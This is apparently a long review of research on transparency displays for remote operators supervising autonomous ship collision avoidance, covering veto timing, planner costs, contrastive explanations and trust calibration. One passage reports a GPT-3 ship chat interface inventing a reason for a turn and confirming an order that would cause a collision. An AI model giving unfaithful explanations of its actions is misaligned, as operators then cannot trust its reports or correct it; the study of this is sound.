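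His version takes its terms from a DNV guideline for autonomous ships. In condition detection, the software finds the objects around the ship. In condition analysis, it works out which pose a risk. In action planning, it chooses a manoeuvre, and in action control, it carries it out.

The model gives categories of information for a display but doesn't specify what belongs in each. For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and studied the COLREGs. From this he listed the goals and decisions in avoiding a collision, and the information each decision requires, first for a conventional bridge and then for someone supervising software. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) sorted this information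 by stage, and made each stage a layer that a display can show or leave out.

Showing every layer at once would probably overload the supervisor, so the designers needed to prioritise. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, worked backwards from the decision. They reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then how it reached its plan.

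The simplest display shows the planned track on a radar screen, with the label "GW" for "give way" and a panel listing the current and next actions. A fuller version adds the analysis, colouring the ship on a collision course red and another that matters during the manoeuvre orange. It also labels the type of encounter and vessel, and an indicator around own ship shows where it can manoeuvre in the next six minutes. The most detailed version also identifies every detected object and shows the state of the sensors.

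Two navigators tried these displays in five traffic situations and described aloud how they thought the system would resolve each one. Van de Merwe and colleagues used the navigators' comments to revise the design. This was a sensible way to find confusing symbols, though two people are too few to show how often others would misread them.

Showing the decision first suits an operator who has just responded to an alarm. But a plan based on a wrong radar track looks as tidy as one based on a correct track. Even the simplest display should therefore show any sensor fault that could change the manoeuvre.

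### The layers in the crossing encounter

Suppose the software in the crossing encounter plans to wait two minutes before making its 40° turn, to give the operator time to object. The wait reduces the passing distance from 1.7 to 1.5 miles. The table shows what each layer could contain.

| Stage | What the software produces | What the operator could see |
|---|---|---|
| Condition detection | Detected objects | One ship 6.0 miles off, bearing 048°, steering 270° at 12 knots, "radar + AIS" |
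| Condition analysis | Assessed risk and applicable rule | That ship in red, with "Crossing, give way, Rule 15" and "CPA 0.35 miles in 21 min if course held" |
| Action planning | Planned manoeuvre | A track that bends to starboard 0.4 miles ahead, "040° in 2:00" and "Passing 1.5 miles astern in 16 min" |
| Action control | Progress of the manoeuvre | Before the turn, "On 000°". During it, "017°, turning to 040°" and an updated CPA |

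Van de Merwe and colleagues give the last stage no separate layer in their screen designs. They point out that the system processes no information at this stage and only executes its decision, so they show the current action beside the planned one.

An operator ashore cannot feel the ship turn, so the display needs to show clearly whether it is turning. If the rudder jams before a planned turn to starboard, the planned track still curves to starboard while the ship continues straight ahead. The display should compare the actual turn with the planned one and raise an alert if the ship falls behind. It should also show the ordered heading separately from the measured heading, because the ship may have received an order but not yet turned.

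### How far ahead to draw the track

The design by van de Merwe and colleagues draws the planned track in three six-minute steps. In the crossing encounter, these 18 minutes are just enough to show own ship passing astern of the other ship. The line ends more than a mile and a half from the original route, and the operator can see very little of how the ship will return to it.

The return leg can matter more than the first turn. If the software plans to turn back onto 320° as soon as the ships reach their closest point, 1.5 miles apart, they would approach each other again and pass at about 1.2 miles, 22 minutes from now. This second pass would lie beyond the end of the line, so an operator could accept the plan thinking that the ships would stay at least 1.5 miles apart.

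Own ship would rejoin its route after about 31 minutes. The display should draw the whole detour and give the smallest CPA anywhere along it. It could use a lighter line after the first pass, because a projection half an hour ahead depends on the other ship holding its course that long.

A longer line creates a new problem because it can make the ships look on the chart as if they would collide when they would not. Own ship's return leg would cross the other ship's projected track, but about six and a half minutes after the other ship had passed that point. The operator can see this gap only if the display marks the time along both lines.

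*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) reports a similar misreading in a small simulator study. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, acted as operators in charge of eight ships. When one ship sent a request for help, they went to its simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre. They could follow the suggested route or choose their own. The suggestion was a dotted red line on the electronic chart, with no reasons or timing. An experienced navigator had drawn the routes beforehand, but the students believed a working system had generated them.

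In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The suggested route passed astern of the first and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. It looked to the students as if the ship would turn to port and pass ahead of both. Five of the seven said suggestions were much harder to understand when more than one other ship was involved.

All seven asked to be able to fast-forward the situation and see how the manoeuvre would turn out. They also proposed a pair of animations, one with the manoeuvre and one without. Both ideas would help with a complicated plan, but an operator with only a minute to spare may not have the time or attention for them. Matching marks showing where every ship would be at 6, 12, 18 and 24 minutes would be quicker to read. The operator could then run the animation if the marks were too crowded or the plan still looked wrong.

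### A plan that keeps changing

The published layers are static images, but a working collision avoidance system may recompute its plan every few seconds as new sensor data arrive. If the screen redraws the planned route each time, the plan can appear to change when nothing at sea has changed.

Suppose in the crossing encounter the software always chooses the smallest immediate turn to starboard that keeps the ships at least 1.5 miles apart. With perfect data, this is a turn of about 36°. Each degree of error in the other ship's estimated course changes the turn by about one degree, and three minutes of radar data can leave a standard error of about 3°. Measurement error alone could therefore make the planned turn drift between 30° and 42°. The far end of an 18-minute line would move by about three-quarters of a mile, and an operator who saw this often would learn to ignore it.

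Once the software has announced a plan, it should keep to it unless the plan becomes unsafe or a new one is better by a set margin. This would also keep the line on the screen steady. Smoothing only the line would be worse, because the operator might approve a turn of 36° after the software had already changed the plan to 42°.

When the plan changes, the size of the change should determine how the display shows it. The display can just redraw the line for a correction of two or three degrees. If the ship will now turn the other way, pass ahead instead of astern, or turn much earlier, the operator needs an alert and a short reason, such as "Other ship has altered course". The old track could stay on the screen in grey for a few seconds so the operator can see what changed.

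Each approval must also apply to a particular plan. If an operator approves a turn to starboard and the software then changes the plan to a turn to port, the approval should lapse. It could still cover small corrections within a stated range, perhaps 5° of course and 30 seconds of timing. Otherwise the operator would have to approve the same manoeuvre repeatedly and would probably stop reading the requests.

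### The last moment for a veto

In the crossing encounter, a two-minute countdown shows when the ship will turn, but not how long the operator would have to find an alternative after rejecting the turn.

If the operator stops the turn with one second left, own ship continues towards a pass at 0.35 miles. The same 40° turn would still leave a mile if made within about seven and a half minutes from now, so the operator would have about five and a half minutes to reconsider. After that, the ship would need a larger turn. The display could show both times, for example "Turns in 2:00" and "40° turn leaves 1 mile until 7:30". If it showed only the first, an operator might hurry to approve a plan they did not understand, or reject it without realising how soon they would have to act.

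The veto button should also let the operator see what rejecting the plan would do. When the operator selects "Hold course", the screen could draw that course with its CPA before asking for confirmation. This is a simple version of the paired animations that Madsen's students wanted. The extra step must be fast, because an operator who sees a boat that the ship has not detected in the path of the turn has no time to go through a menu.

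An operator should also be able to stop a turn after it has begun, but by then the officer on the other ship may have noticed the turn and be relying on it. A ship that starts turning to starboard and then straightens up could be more confusing than one that never turned. Once the rudder has moved, the display should therefore change "Cancel turn" to "Stop turning" and update the predicted closest point of approach for each option.

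A longer countdown helps an operator who is busy with another ship, but delaying the turn reduces the passing distance. It is better to gain time by showing the plan earlier. Twenty-one minutes before the encounter as described, the ships were 12 miles apart. If the sensors had detected the other ship by then, the software could have displayed a provisional turn while there was still plenty of time to change it. Provisional plans should appear without an alarm, because some would turn out to be unnecessary.

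Drawing on Endsley, Van de Merwe also warns in the talk that transparency has limited effect if the supervisor has no means of control. If a screen described the coming turn perfectly but the operator had no practical way to stop it, the operator would be responsible for the turn but have little influence over it.

### Marking who will act

A countdown to a turn can mean that the ship will turn unless the operator objects, or that it will turn only if the operator approves. A small mode label in the corner of the screen is easy to overlook, so the display should show which meaning applies at the planned turning point. The labels "Will turn in 2:00" and "Needs approval within 2:00" are hard to confuse, even where suppliers use different line styles.

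Zhang and colleagues describe two supervisory roles. A backup operator follows the incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a passive-control operator stands by until the system sends a request for help. If one desk has ships under both arrangements, the fleet overview needs to show which role applies to each ship. Otherwise, the operator could wait for a request from a ship they are supposed to be monitoring.

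The mode also affects what a planned track means. Once the operator takes manual control, the software may keep calculating a route, but the ship will no longer follow it. The display should then remove the line or clearly mark it as advice. Otherwise, the operator might relax, believing that the ship is about to turn.

For an operator on standby, silence can mean that the ship has no problem or that its messages are not getting through. The mode label should therefore include the time of the ship's last confirmation, and the screen should mark the mode as unknown if that confirmation is too old.

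### Sending the plan to other ships

The officer on the other ship would also benefit from knowing about the turn. Rule 17 initially requires that officer to keep course and speed, and they may become worried if own ship does nothing visible for two minutes. Zhang and colleagues propose standardised communication of routes and intentions, and data sharing through the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), a maritime radio system for digital messages.

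An autonomous ship could send its next few waypoints, with times, to another ship, which could draw them on its chart. The autonomous ship should send a plan only once it has settled on one, and explicitly withdraw that plan if it changes. If it sent every recalculated version, the other ship's officer would have even less chance than the remote operator of telling a small correction from a new decision.

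The operator's screen should show which version of its plan the ship has sent and whether anyone has acknowledged it. If the operator vetoes a turn after other ships have received the message announcing it, cancelling that message is as important as cancelling the turn. Boats without the equipment to receive these messages would get neither the announcement nor the cancellation, so the manoeuvre still has to be early and large enough for people to recognise by eye or on radar.

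### What experiments in other fields found

These design choices rest on the assumption that people supervise better when they can see what the automation is doing. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews the experimental evidence published from 2000 to the beginning of 2021. The review covers 17 studies, selected from 1,714 records, that compared different degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Just over half were military, the others came from fields such as road transport, aviation and nuclear power, and none came from commercial shipping.

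| What the studies measured | Main results |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness (nine studies) | Some found an improvement and others no effect |
| Mental workload | Two found an increase; the others that reported results found no change or a reduction |
| Operator performance | More correct decisions and faster responses in several studies, but no gain or a decline in some tasks |

Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency looks promising when people respond to the automation's proposals or supervise it and can step in. Both roles resemble a remote operator's work. The case is weaker for people who only monitor, a role closer to that of an operator watching a ship whose actions never need approval.

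The most relevant result for planned tracks is that displaying an uncrewed aircraft's previous, present or projected flight path improved operators' situation awareness. In another experiment, however, people's awareness was no better when a robot's message included the expected outcome of a turn ("in order to avoid a collision") than when it reported only what the robot saw and did. A drawn path may help because it gives people information they would otherwise have to work out, while the robot's extra words stated something fairly obvious.

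Where the information appears may also matter. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators responded faster and noticed more deviations when the display showed automatic activity next to the relevant equipment. With automation that ran the whole plant and showed its activity on separate screens, operators did not perform better overall and noticed fewer deviations. The automation differed as well as the layout, so the layout may not explain the results. Still, the comparison is some reason to draw the planned turn on the chart rather than describe it on a separate "autonomy" screen.

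The review's evidence is uneven. Twelve of the 17 studies tested people who were not experts in the task, often students, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Results also depended on how the studies measured awareness. In one study, transparency improved participants' answers to questions asked during the task (SAGAT) but had no effect on their own ratings of their awareness.

### Tests with navigators

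Van de Merwe then tested his layers with 34 navigators. For the experiment, he and his colleagues built 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator, half of low complexity and half of high. Own ship could manoeuvre freely in the simple situations, while in the complex ones something such as a buoy or another vessel restricted the avoiding manoeuvre. They included crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, and situations with no risk of collision. Participants were to judge whether they could understand each situation while supervising the collision avoidance system.

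The experiment tested how transparency and complexity affect situation awareness, mental workload and task performance. Complexity matters because a layer that is useful in open water could become clutter in a crowded strait. The thesis reports effects on situation awareness and task performance, but none on mental workload. It concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision, which implies that the gains outweighed any drawbacks.

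This evidence is more relevant than the earlier experiments with students and military robots, because the participants were navigators and the display dealt with collisions at sea. The workload result also agrees with most of the review. It does not show that the same layers would add no workload for an operator watching six ships at once, where reading one ship's reasons takes attention away from the other five. A small gain in awareness also might not justify the space the layers take up on the chart.

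In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) built their transparency layers around the operator's awareness instead of the software's stages. The layers use labels, diagrams and simulations to support perception, understanding and projection. Nautical students and licensed navigators tried them in a simulator, where the researchers measured participants' situation awareness with SAGAT and asked how satisfied they were.

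Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, the third level of awareness. This fits the earlier pilot, in which every student asked for a fast-forward function. But the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and Madsen and colleagues noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

Madsen (2024), in *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, summarised his work more positively. He listed better performance with transparency layers and improved level 3 awareness, and called the system's projection the most important information. This is compatible with the mixed results, because an operator can predict the ship's movement better without noticing more of its current surroundings, possibly because watching a simulation of the next 20 minutes leaves less time to look at the present traffic.

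Madsen's summary also mentions refraining from intervention when necessary. This passive behaviour is harder to interpret, because leaving the ship's plan alone is right only if the plan is good. A count of interventions is therefore a poor measure of operator performance unless the researchers separate good plans from bad ones.

The two research groups agree that transparency can help navigators supervise a collision avoidance system. Their results suggest different answers about how broadly it helps, but they tested different displays, so the results do not directly contradict each other. The projection has the best support, so the planned track and expected closest point of approach (CPA) should be visible by default. Sensor details and the full analysis can stay hidden until the operator asks for them or a fault makes them relevant.

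### When the plan is wrong

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) looked more directly at how people respond to bad advice. Psychology students steered a simplified ship on their own computers. An automated aid recommended turning to port or starboard to avoid another vessel, and was sometimes wrong.

In an experiment with 56 students, half saw the aid's confidence as a percentage beside each recommendation. The aid was right 24 of the 32 times it advised a turn.

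| Aid's advice | Followed by students who saw its confidence | Followed by students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76% | 75% |
| Wrong | 61% | 51% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the confidence figure changed what the students did. This conflicts with the 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which showing uncertainty helped people reject bad advice.

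The confidence figures on the screen may explain part of the disappointing result. On the easiest problems, the aid was always right but displayed a confidence of 75–80%. On the hardest, it was right about 59% of the time and displayed 65–69%. Displayed confidence fell by only about ten points while accuracy fell by about 40, so the students could hardly tell from the number when to doubt the aid. The experiment is better evidence against showing poorly calibrated confidence than against showing confidence at all.

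In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand which criteria the aid used, including the rules of the road. The students followed correct advice to turn to port, against the usual rule, 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose aid ignored the rules. The explanation may have caused the improvement, but the researchers had also changed how the aid made its recommendations, and the two studies used separate groups of students. Participants still followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85% in the earlier study.

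All these experiments had far more bad plans than a ship in service should have. In Madsen's pilot, half of the suggested routes were less than ideal, though none would have caused a collision. The aid used by Pharmer and colleagues gave wrong advice on an eighth of its recommended turns in one experiment and a quarter in the other. An operator who has watched several hundred good turns in a row has much less reason to keep checking than someone who meets a bad plan every few minutes, so the passive tendency that Madsen and colleagues saw in a short simulation could become stronger over months of work.

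Small samples make it hard to rule out serious mistakes. Suppose 34 navigators each faced one unexpected failure and all of them noticed it. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true chance of missing such a failure could still be as high as about 8%, which would not be reassuring if the failure might lead to a collision.

Van de Merwe and colleagues also excluded bad weather, technical faults and groundings from the prepared situations, and put own ship in conflict with only one other ship at a time. These limits made the experiment easier to control, but a real emergency may combine several of the excluded conditions.

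No layer of the plan can show an object that is missing from the software's picture. The display should therefore keep the shading for areas the sensors cannot cover visible beneath the planned track, so the operator can tell when the ship is about to turn into one of those areas.

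## Explaining why the ship chose that manoeuvre

A planned track on the chart shows the operator that the ship will turn 40° to starboard, but not why the software chose this over a smaller turn to port. If the display doesn't give the reason, the operator has to work it out or trust the plan without knowing it. The reason the software can give depends on how it made the choice.

### How a planner scores its options

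*Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro) describes a planner that simulates a fixed set of manoeuvres, gives each a penalty score and selects the one with the lowest score. The basic set combines 13 course offsets, from 90° to port to 90° to starboard in steps of 15°, with four engine settings (normal speed, slow, stop and full reverse), for 52 candidates. The planner repeats the simulations about every five seconds with the latest sensor data and sends the selected manoeuvre to the autopilot. Engineers call this method simulation-based model predictive control.

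The cost of a candidate is

$$H = \max_{i,t}\bigl[C_i(t)\,R_i(t) + \kappa_i\,\mu_i(t)\bigr] + f + g$$

where *i* runs over the other ships and *t* over moments in the simulated future.

- **Collision risk (*CR*).** *C* grows with the square of the ships' relative speed, because a faster collision does more damage. *R* is zero while the ships stay further apart than a chosen safe distance. Inside that distance, it typically rises with the fourth power, so halving the distance multiplies the risk by 16. A danger ten minutes away also counts twice as much as the same danger twenty minutes away.
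- **Rule compliance (*κμ*).** *μ* is 1 if the simulated track breaks Rule 14 of the COLREGs, on ships meeting head-on, or Rule 15, on crossing. Otherwise it is 0. *κ* is the size of the penalty.
- **Deviation and change (*f*).** A candidate costs more if it departs from the planned course and speed, or from the last command. The charge for changing commands stops the ship from switching between manoeuvres every few seconds. Turns to port generally cost more than turns to starboard.
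- **Grounding (*g*).** This penalty comes from the chart.

Somebody has to choose the weights, because physics does not determine them. Johansen and colleagues call this choice critically important and say it involves economic, ethical and legal considerations as well as technical ones. The planner's explanation for a turn therefore partly reflects what its designers or owners chose to prioritise.

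### From costs to a sentence

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, turn these costs into short explanations. They use a version of the planner with seven cost terms and leave out grounding. Their explanations are contrastive, answering "Why this manoeuvre instead of that one?" rather than listing every cause. Social science research suggests that this is usually what people want to know when they ask why something complicated happened.

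The method has five steps:

1. Take the track the planner chose.
2. Pick an alternative. One is always the original route. The other has a feature a navigator might have in mind, such as a turn to port or a lower speed, and the software takes the cheapest candidate with that feature.
3. Compare the two tracks on each cost term, and find the term on which the chosen track saves most.
4. Translate that term into something navigators use. Collision risk becomes the CPA, the rule penalty becomes a rule number, and deviation becomes a course or speed offset.
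5. Put the result into a prepared sentence.

In the crossing encounter, the operator might well ask why the ship doesn't make the smaller turn to port. The costs in the table are illustrative and assume a safe distance of 1.5 miles, course options 10° apart and weights picked for the example. The table omits terms that are zero for all three tracks.

| Cost term | Hold course | 40° to starboard | 20° to port |
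|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 530 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule compliance | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Deviation from planned course | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Change from last command | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 550 | 10 | 27 |

The starboard turn's main advantage over holding course is lower collision risk, so the explanation would be "CPA 1.7 miles instead of 0.35". Its main advantage over the turn to port is rule compliance, so the explanation would be "Complies with Rule 15; the turn to port does not".

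The second sentence is more useful because the turn to port is a smaller detour, and an operator looking only at the chart could reasonably prefer it. But the method considers only the terms on which the chosen track is better, so the sentence omits the starboard turn's larger course deviation. Adding "20° more course change" would show the operator this disadvantage too.

The largest saving also may not have decided the choice. One way to check is to remove a term and see whether the preference changes. Without the rule penalty, the turn to port would total 7 and beat the turn to starboard, so Rule 15 was decisive. Without the collision risk, holding course would still total 20, against 10 for turning. The CPA sentence is true, but the ship would have turned even if the planner had ignored the CPA.

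If the rule penalty were 2 instead of 20, the planner would choose the turn to port, at a cost of 9, and the explanation would become "Course offset 20° instead of 40°". A navigator would immediately see that this is a bad reason for crossing ahead of a ship that own ship should avoid. I think this is the best argument for such explanations, because a line on the chart would not show that the planner's penalties were badly set.

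### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues showed their explanations to four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters on a simulated ferry route in calm weather: one ship head-on, one crossing, two head-on, and finally two ships, one that the autonomous ship should give way to and one that should give way to it. The screen showed the proposed track, the original route and one alternative, with an explanation under each comparison. The officers could pause and rewind before accepting the manoeuvre or declining it and taking over.

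| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One ship, head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One ship, crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two ships, head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two ships, crossing | 3 | 1 |

Afterwards, the officers rated the explanations from 0 to 10 on six questions. They generally found the explanations useful for supervision and for understanding the system's reasoning, and were positive about having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough to base a decision on, and their answers about reacting quickly suggested extra workload.

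In the third encounter, the three officers who declined wanted to talk to the other ships and then make a manoeuvre that breaks a COLREGs rule. Rewording the explanation could not have met this objection, because the planner has no cost term for an agreement made by radio. It can only compare tracks it has simulated, using criteria its designers programmed. The explanation may still have been useful if it helped the officers see that the planner's comparison left out what they would have done. The one officer who accepted also seems to have found the comparison useful, as a participant said it made that decision easier.

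The study can't show whether explanations improved the officers' decisions, because nobody judged the same encounters without them. Jose and colleagues leave that question open. They also warn of a novelty effect, in which people rate something highly because it is new and approve of it less as they use it. With only four people and sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, a novelty effect seems a serious possibility.

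The simulated ship was also an easy case, an eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots with perfect data on the positions of other vessels. One officer thought explanations would matter more on large ships, because they respond slowly and a poor choice is harder to undo. That is plausible, and it would favour using the method on cargo ships, but nobody has tested it there.

One officer thought it was pointless to show speed reductions as alternatives, because navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they must. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. The researchers picked the feature for each encounter by hand, so the study does not show that the software can predict which alternative an operator has in mind.

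### Citing a rule

The simplest explanation is a rule number. Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that trace a decision back to the COLREGs, and "Rule 15" takes almost no time to read. It explains why own ship gives way, but not why the turn is 40° instead of 60° or why the ship turns now instead of in five minutes, because the rule specifies neither the size nor the timing of the turn.

A rule number also helps less with several ships. In Jose and colleagues' fourth encounter, own ship had to give way to one vessel while another had to give way to it. Citing both rules would be correct but would not show the operator how the planner reconciled them. Comparing the chosen manoeuvre with a specific alternative could show this, for instance if a smaller turn would have left too little room for the second ship.

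### Explaining a learned controller

Some controllers have no list of costs to display. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) examines a neural network that learned to dock a ship in a simulated Trondheim harbour over about six million trial steps. The network receives nine inputs, including the distance to the berth, the ship's speed and the nearest obstacle, and directly sets the force and angle of two thrusters and the force of a third. Its designers specified the rewards used in training, but the finished network doesn't add them up before each command.

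Gjærum and colleagues therefore train a second model to imitate the first. A linear model tree sorts each situation by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ship is within a certain distance of the berth, and ends at a "leaf" with a simple formula for each thruster setting. While the network steers, the tree runs beside it and shows how much each input contributed. If *a* is an input's coefficient in the leaf's formula and *x* its present value, its importance is

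$$I_f = \frac{a_f x_f}{\sum_j |a_j x_j|}$$

For example, if distance adds 30 kilonewtons to a thruster's force while speed subtracts 15 and an obstacle subtracts 5, their importances are 60%, −30% and −10%.

This is fast enough for live use, whereas SHAP, a popular method, can be too slow. SHAP and the similar method LIME also vary the inputs to see how the output responds, which can mean testing the network on situations that would never occur. But the formula for the tree's percentages ignores the constant in each leaf, so if the constant in the example were 40 kilonewtons, most of the thrust would be unexplained. It also gives no importance to an input whose value is zero, so a ship at exactly the right angle would show 0% for heading error, even if that was why the thrusters were doing so little. The formula leaves out the questions that led to the leaf, too.

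An operator could hardly read five sets of nine percentages during a docking. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, keep the full plots for developers, who can study them without time pressure. For seafarers and operators, they draw the thruster commands on a picture of the ship and merge the inputs into four: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. They caution that high importance for velocity doesn't mean the ship is going fast, but an operator who sees a long bar marked "Velocity" could easily think so. The bar also doesn't show whether velocity raised or lowered the thrust, because the display adds up importances without their signs.

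For a supervisor, "Obstacle 50%" is a much weaker explanation than "Complies with Rule 15". It identifies a factor in the decision but doesn't show what the ship would have done otherwise. It is probably more useful to a developer trying to find out why the controller misbehaves near a particular quay.

### Asking the ship in words

Hodne and Skåden (2022), in *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*, connected a chat window to the language model GPT-3 so that people could ask about an autonomous ship's actions. They tested it with seven ship officers and two operators of vessel traffic services, which direct ships from shore. The participants played people dealing with the ship, called *Automat Express*, rather than its remote operators, but a remote operator would want to ask much the same questions.

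Eight of the nine felt afterwards that they understood the situation, and the system scored 67.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Individual conversations went less well. One officer asked three times why the ship had changed course, and each time GPT-3 answered that it was avoiding a collision. He said it was like talking to a child with a temper tantrum. He understood the turn only after he asked about the ship's destination and learned that its voyage continued west.

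GPT-3 had no access to a planner. Hodne and Skåden had told it in a few written sentences that the ship was turning west and intended to slow down and pass behind the other vessel to avoid a collision. They gave no separate reason for the turn, so GPT-3 supplied one.

*Automat Express* also accepted instructions far too readily. An officer told it to steer 280° at maximum speed, received a polite confirmation, and laughed that he had just ordered it to hit him. Another typed "x" as a placeholder for the passing distance, and the system confirmed that it would keep a distance of x nautical miles. It also accepted 70.3 miles when speech recognition misheard his 0.3.

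GPT-3 is several generations old, and a current model would probably have asked what "x" meant. But a better model would not fix the main fault, which was that the answers did not come from a planner. It would be safer to use the language model only to interpret the question. If the operator asked "Why not go to port?", the planner would find its best turn to port, compare its score with that of the chosen manoeuvre and fill in the prepared sentence. The chat should not be able to steer the ship, so that an approval or veto always goes through the controls made for it.

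Several officers preferred speech to typing, and some doubted that they could write clearly under stress. So operators in a control centre should probably ask questions by clicking on the alternative track, and use the chat only for questions that the designers didn't foresee.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The reason given for *Automat Express*'s manoeuvre sounded sensible but had nothing to do with its cause. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. An operator can judge from the screen whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. "Turning to avoid a collision" would look just as convincing if a fault had caused the turn.

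Explanations built from a planner's own costs have a clear advantage here because they use the same numbers as the decision, but they can still mislead when those costs are put into words. Johansen and colleagues' planner treats two ships as crossing if their courses differ by more than 68.5°. In the crossing encounter, a turn of 20° to port leaves a difference of 70°, so the planner adds the rule penalty. Turning 30° to port and holding that course would reduce the difference to 60° and remove the penalty, although own ship would still pass ahead of the vessel it should avoid.

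With the illustrative weights, this 30° turn has a total penalty of 11, against 10 for the turn to starboard. It is rejected only because turns to port carry a higher penalty for deviation. The contrastive method would pick course deviation as the term with the largest reduction and produce "Course offset 40° instead of 30°", which sounds like a reason for doing the opposite. Johansen and colleagues allow for a different angle, and designers could translate the extra penalty as "turn to port discouraged", but they would have to find such cases first. A good way would be to generate explanations for thousands of simulated encounters and look for sentences that contradict the choice.

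The planner may also account for uncertainty that the chart doesn't show. In one simulation, several ships approached from port without giving way, and own ship steered a course between them. When Johansen and colleagues had the planner consider errors of 1 metre per second in each ship's speed and 3° in its bearing, own ship stopped and waited. An operator looking at the straight projected tracks would see a gap and a stationary ship. The CPA from those tracks would not explain the stop, so the interface would have to display something like "Too close if the second ship is 3° off its estimated course".

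For a learned controller, the tree explains its own output, which only approximates the network's. Over 1,000 simulated dockings, the first tree's average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each control's range, or about 14° and 17° for the angles of the two main thrusters. When the tree steered, the ship hit something about 3% more often than when the network did, usually after following a very similar path.

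Gjærum and colleagues found the largest differences between the tree's output and the network's in runs where the network failed. The explanation is therefore least reliable when an operator most needs it. They suggest using a large difference to trigger an alarm, which may be the tree's most valuable use for a supervisor. The system can measure the difference continuously because both models receive the same inputs. When it is large, the display should remove the explanation and show "Controller behaving unusually", because a percentage from a tree that doesn't match the network would be worse than no explanation.

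Language models are the hardest case because they can produce a fluent reason for any manoeuvre, including one that never happened. A control centre could test for this by deliberately altering the planner's decision. If someone lowers the penalty for breaking a rule so that the planner turns to port, and the chat still gives good seamanship as the reason, its explanation does not reflect why the planner chose the turn. The same test works for prepared sentences, and a supplier could run it automatically after every software update.

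### When to explain

A planner that decides every five seconds makes 12 decisions a minute, or 72 for six ships, so nobody could read a reason for each. Jose and colleagues explain only the planner's first departure from the original course or speed. The software simulates the encounter ahead in five-second steps until it reaches that departure, so that the operator has time to read the explanation before it happens. The prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs, so the simulation has to stop at a time limit.

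Even one explanation per manoeuvre may be too many. One of the four officers paid little attention to the text in the first encounter because the track already made the plan clear. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when there were several ships. Opinions on timing were mixed. Jose and colleagues cite Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues' *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety-critical systems* (2025) and propose, as future work, a demand-driven approach in which the operator would get an explanation only on request.

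Showing an explanation only on request keeps the screen clear and suits an operator who already has a question. But an operator has to suspect something before asking. A turn to port that looks like a convenient short cut may raise no suspicion, and an operator who has just arrived from another ship may not know enough to ask. Each request also takes time from a countdown that may last only two minutes.

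Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive system that would estimate the operator's state in real time and use it to decide what to explain and when. They aim to avoid overloading the operator and to make takeovers faster and safer. They review measures of that state, including behaviour, performance and brain activity recorded with electrodes or near-infrared light.

Adapting the display to the operator's estimated state is attractive for handovers and emergencies, where the review finds that unsafe human actions are concentrated. But it adds another piece of software that can be wrong. If the software classified a confused operator as busy, it might remove the explanation that would have helped. A changing display is also harder to learn than a fixed one, and few people would want to wear electrodes for a whole shift.

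A control centre could get much of the benefit from data it already has, such as when the operator last opened a ship's display, how many vessels affect the plan, and whether the manoeuvre is unusual. For a routine turn to starboard for one crossing ship, the display would need to show only the track and "Rule 15". If the plan was a turn to port, a stop or a manoeuvre involving several ships, or if the operator had been away from that ship for more than a few minutes, the display would automatically add one sentence saying why the ship chose this manoeuvre over an alternative. The operator could open further comparisons with one click.

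If the planner later keeps an approved turn for a different reason, perhaps because a second ship has appeared, the operator's approval is based on a reason that no longer applies. The display should mark the new reason, and the centre should store both reasons with the planner scores behind them. The planner would score about 10,000 candidate tracks over the 16 minutes to the closest point, and an investigator who had only the final explanatory sentence could not check whether it was true.

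## Matching operators' trust to the system's reliability

An operator can read an accurate explanation of one turn and then accept the next bad turn without checking it. Whether this happens depends partly on how much the operator trusts the collision avoidance system and whether the system is reliable enough in the current conditions to deserve that trust.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the time available.

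### Too high, too low or too coarse

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust automation beyond its abilities tend to rely on it where they shouldn't. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. Too little trust leads people to reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

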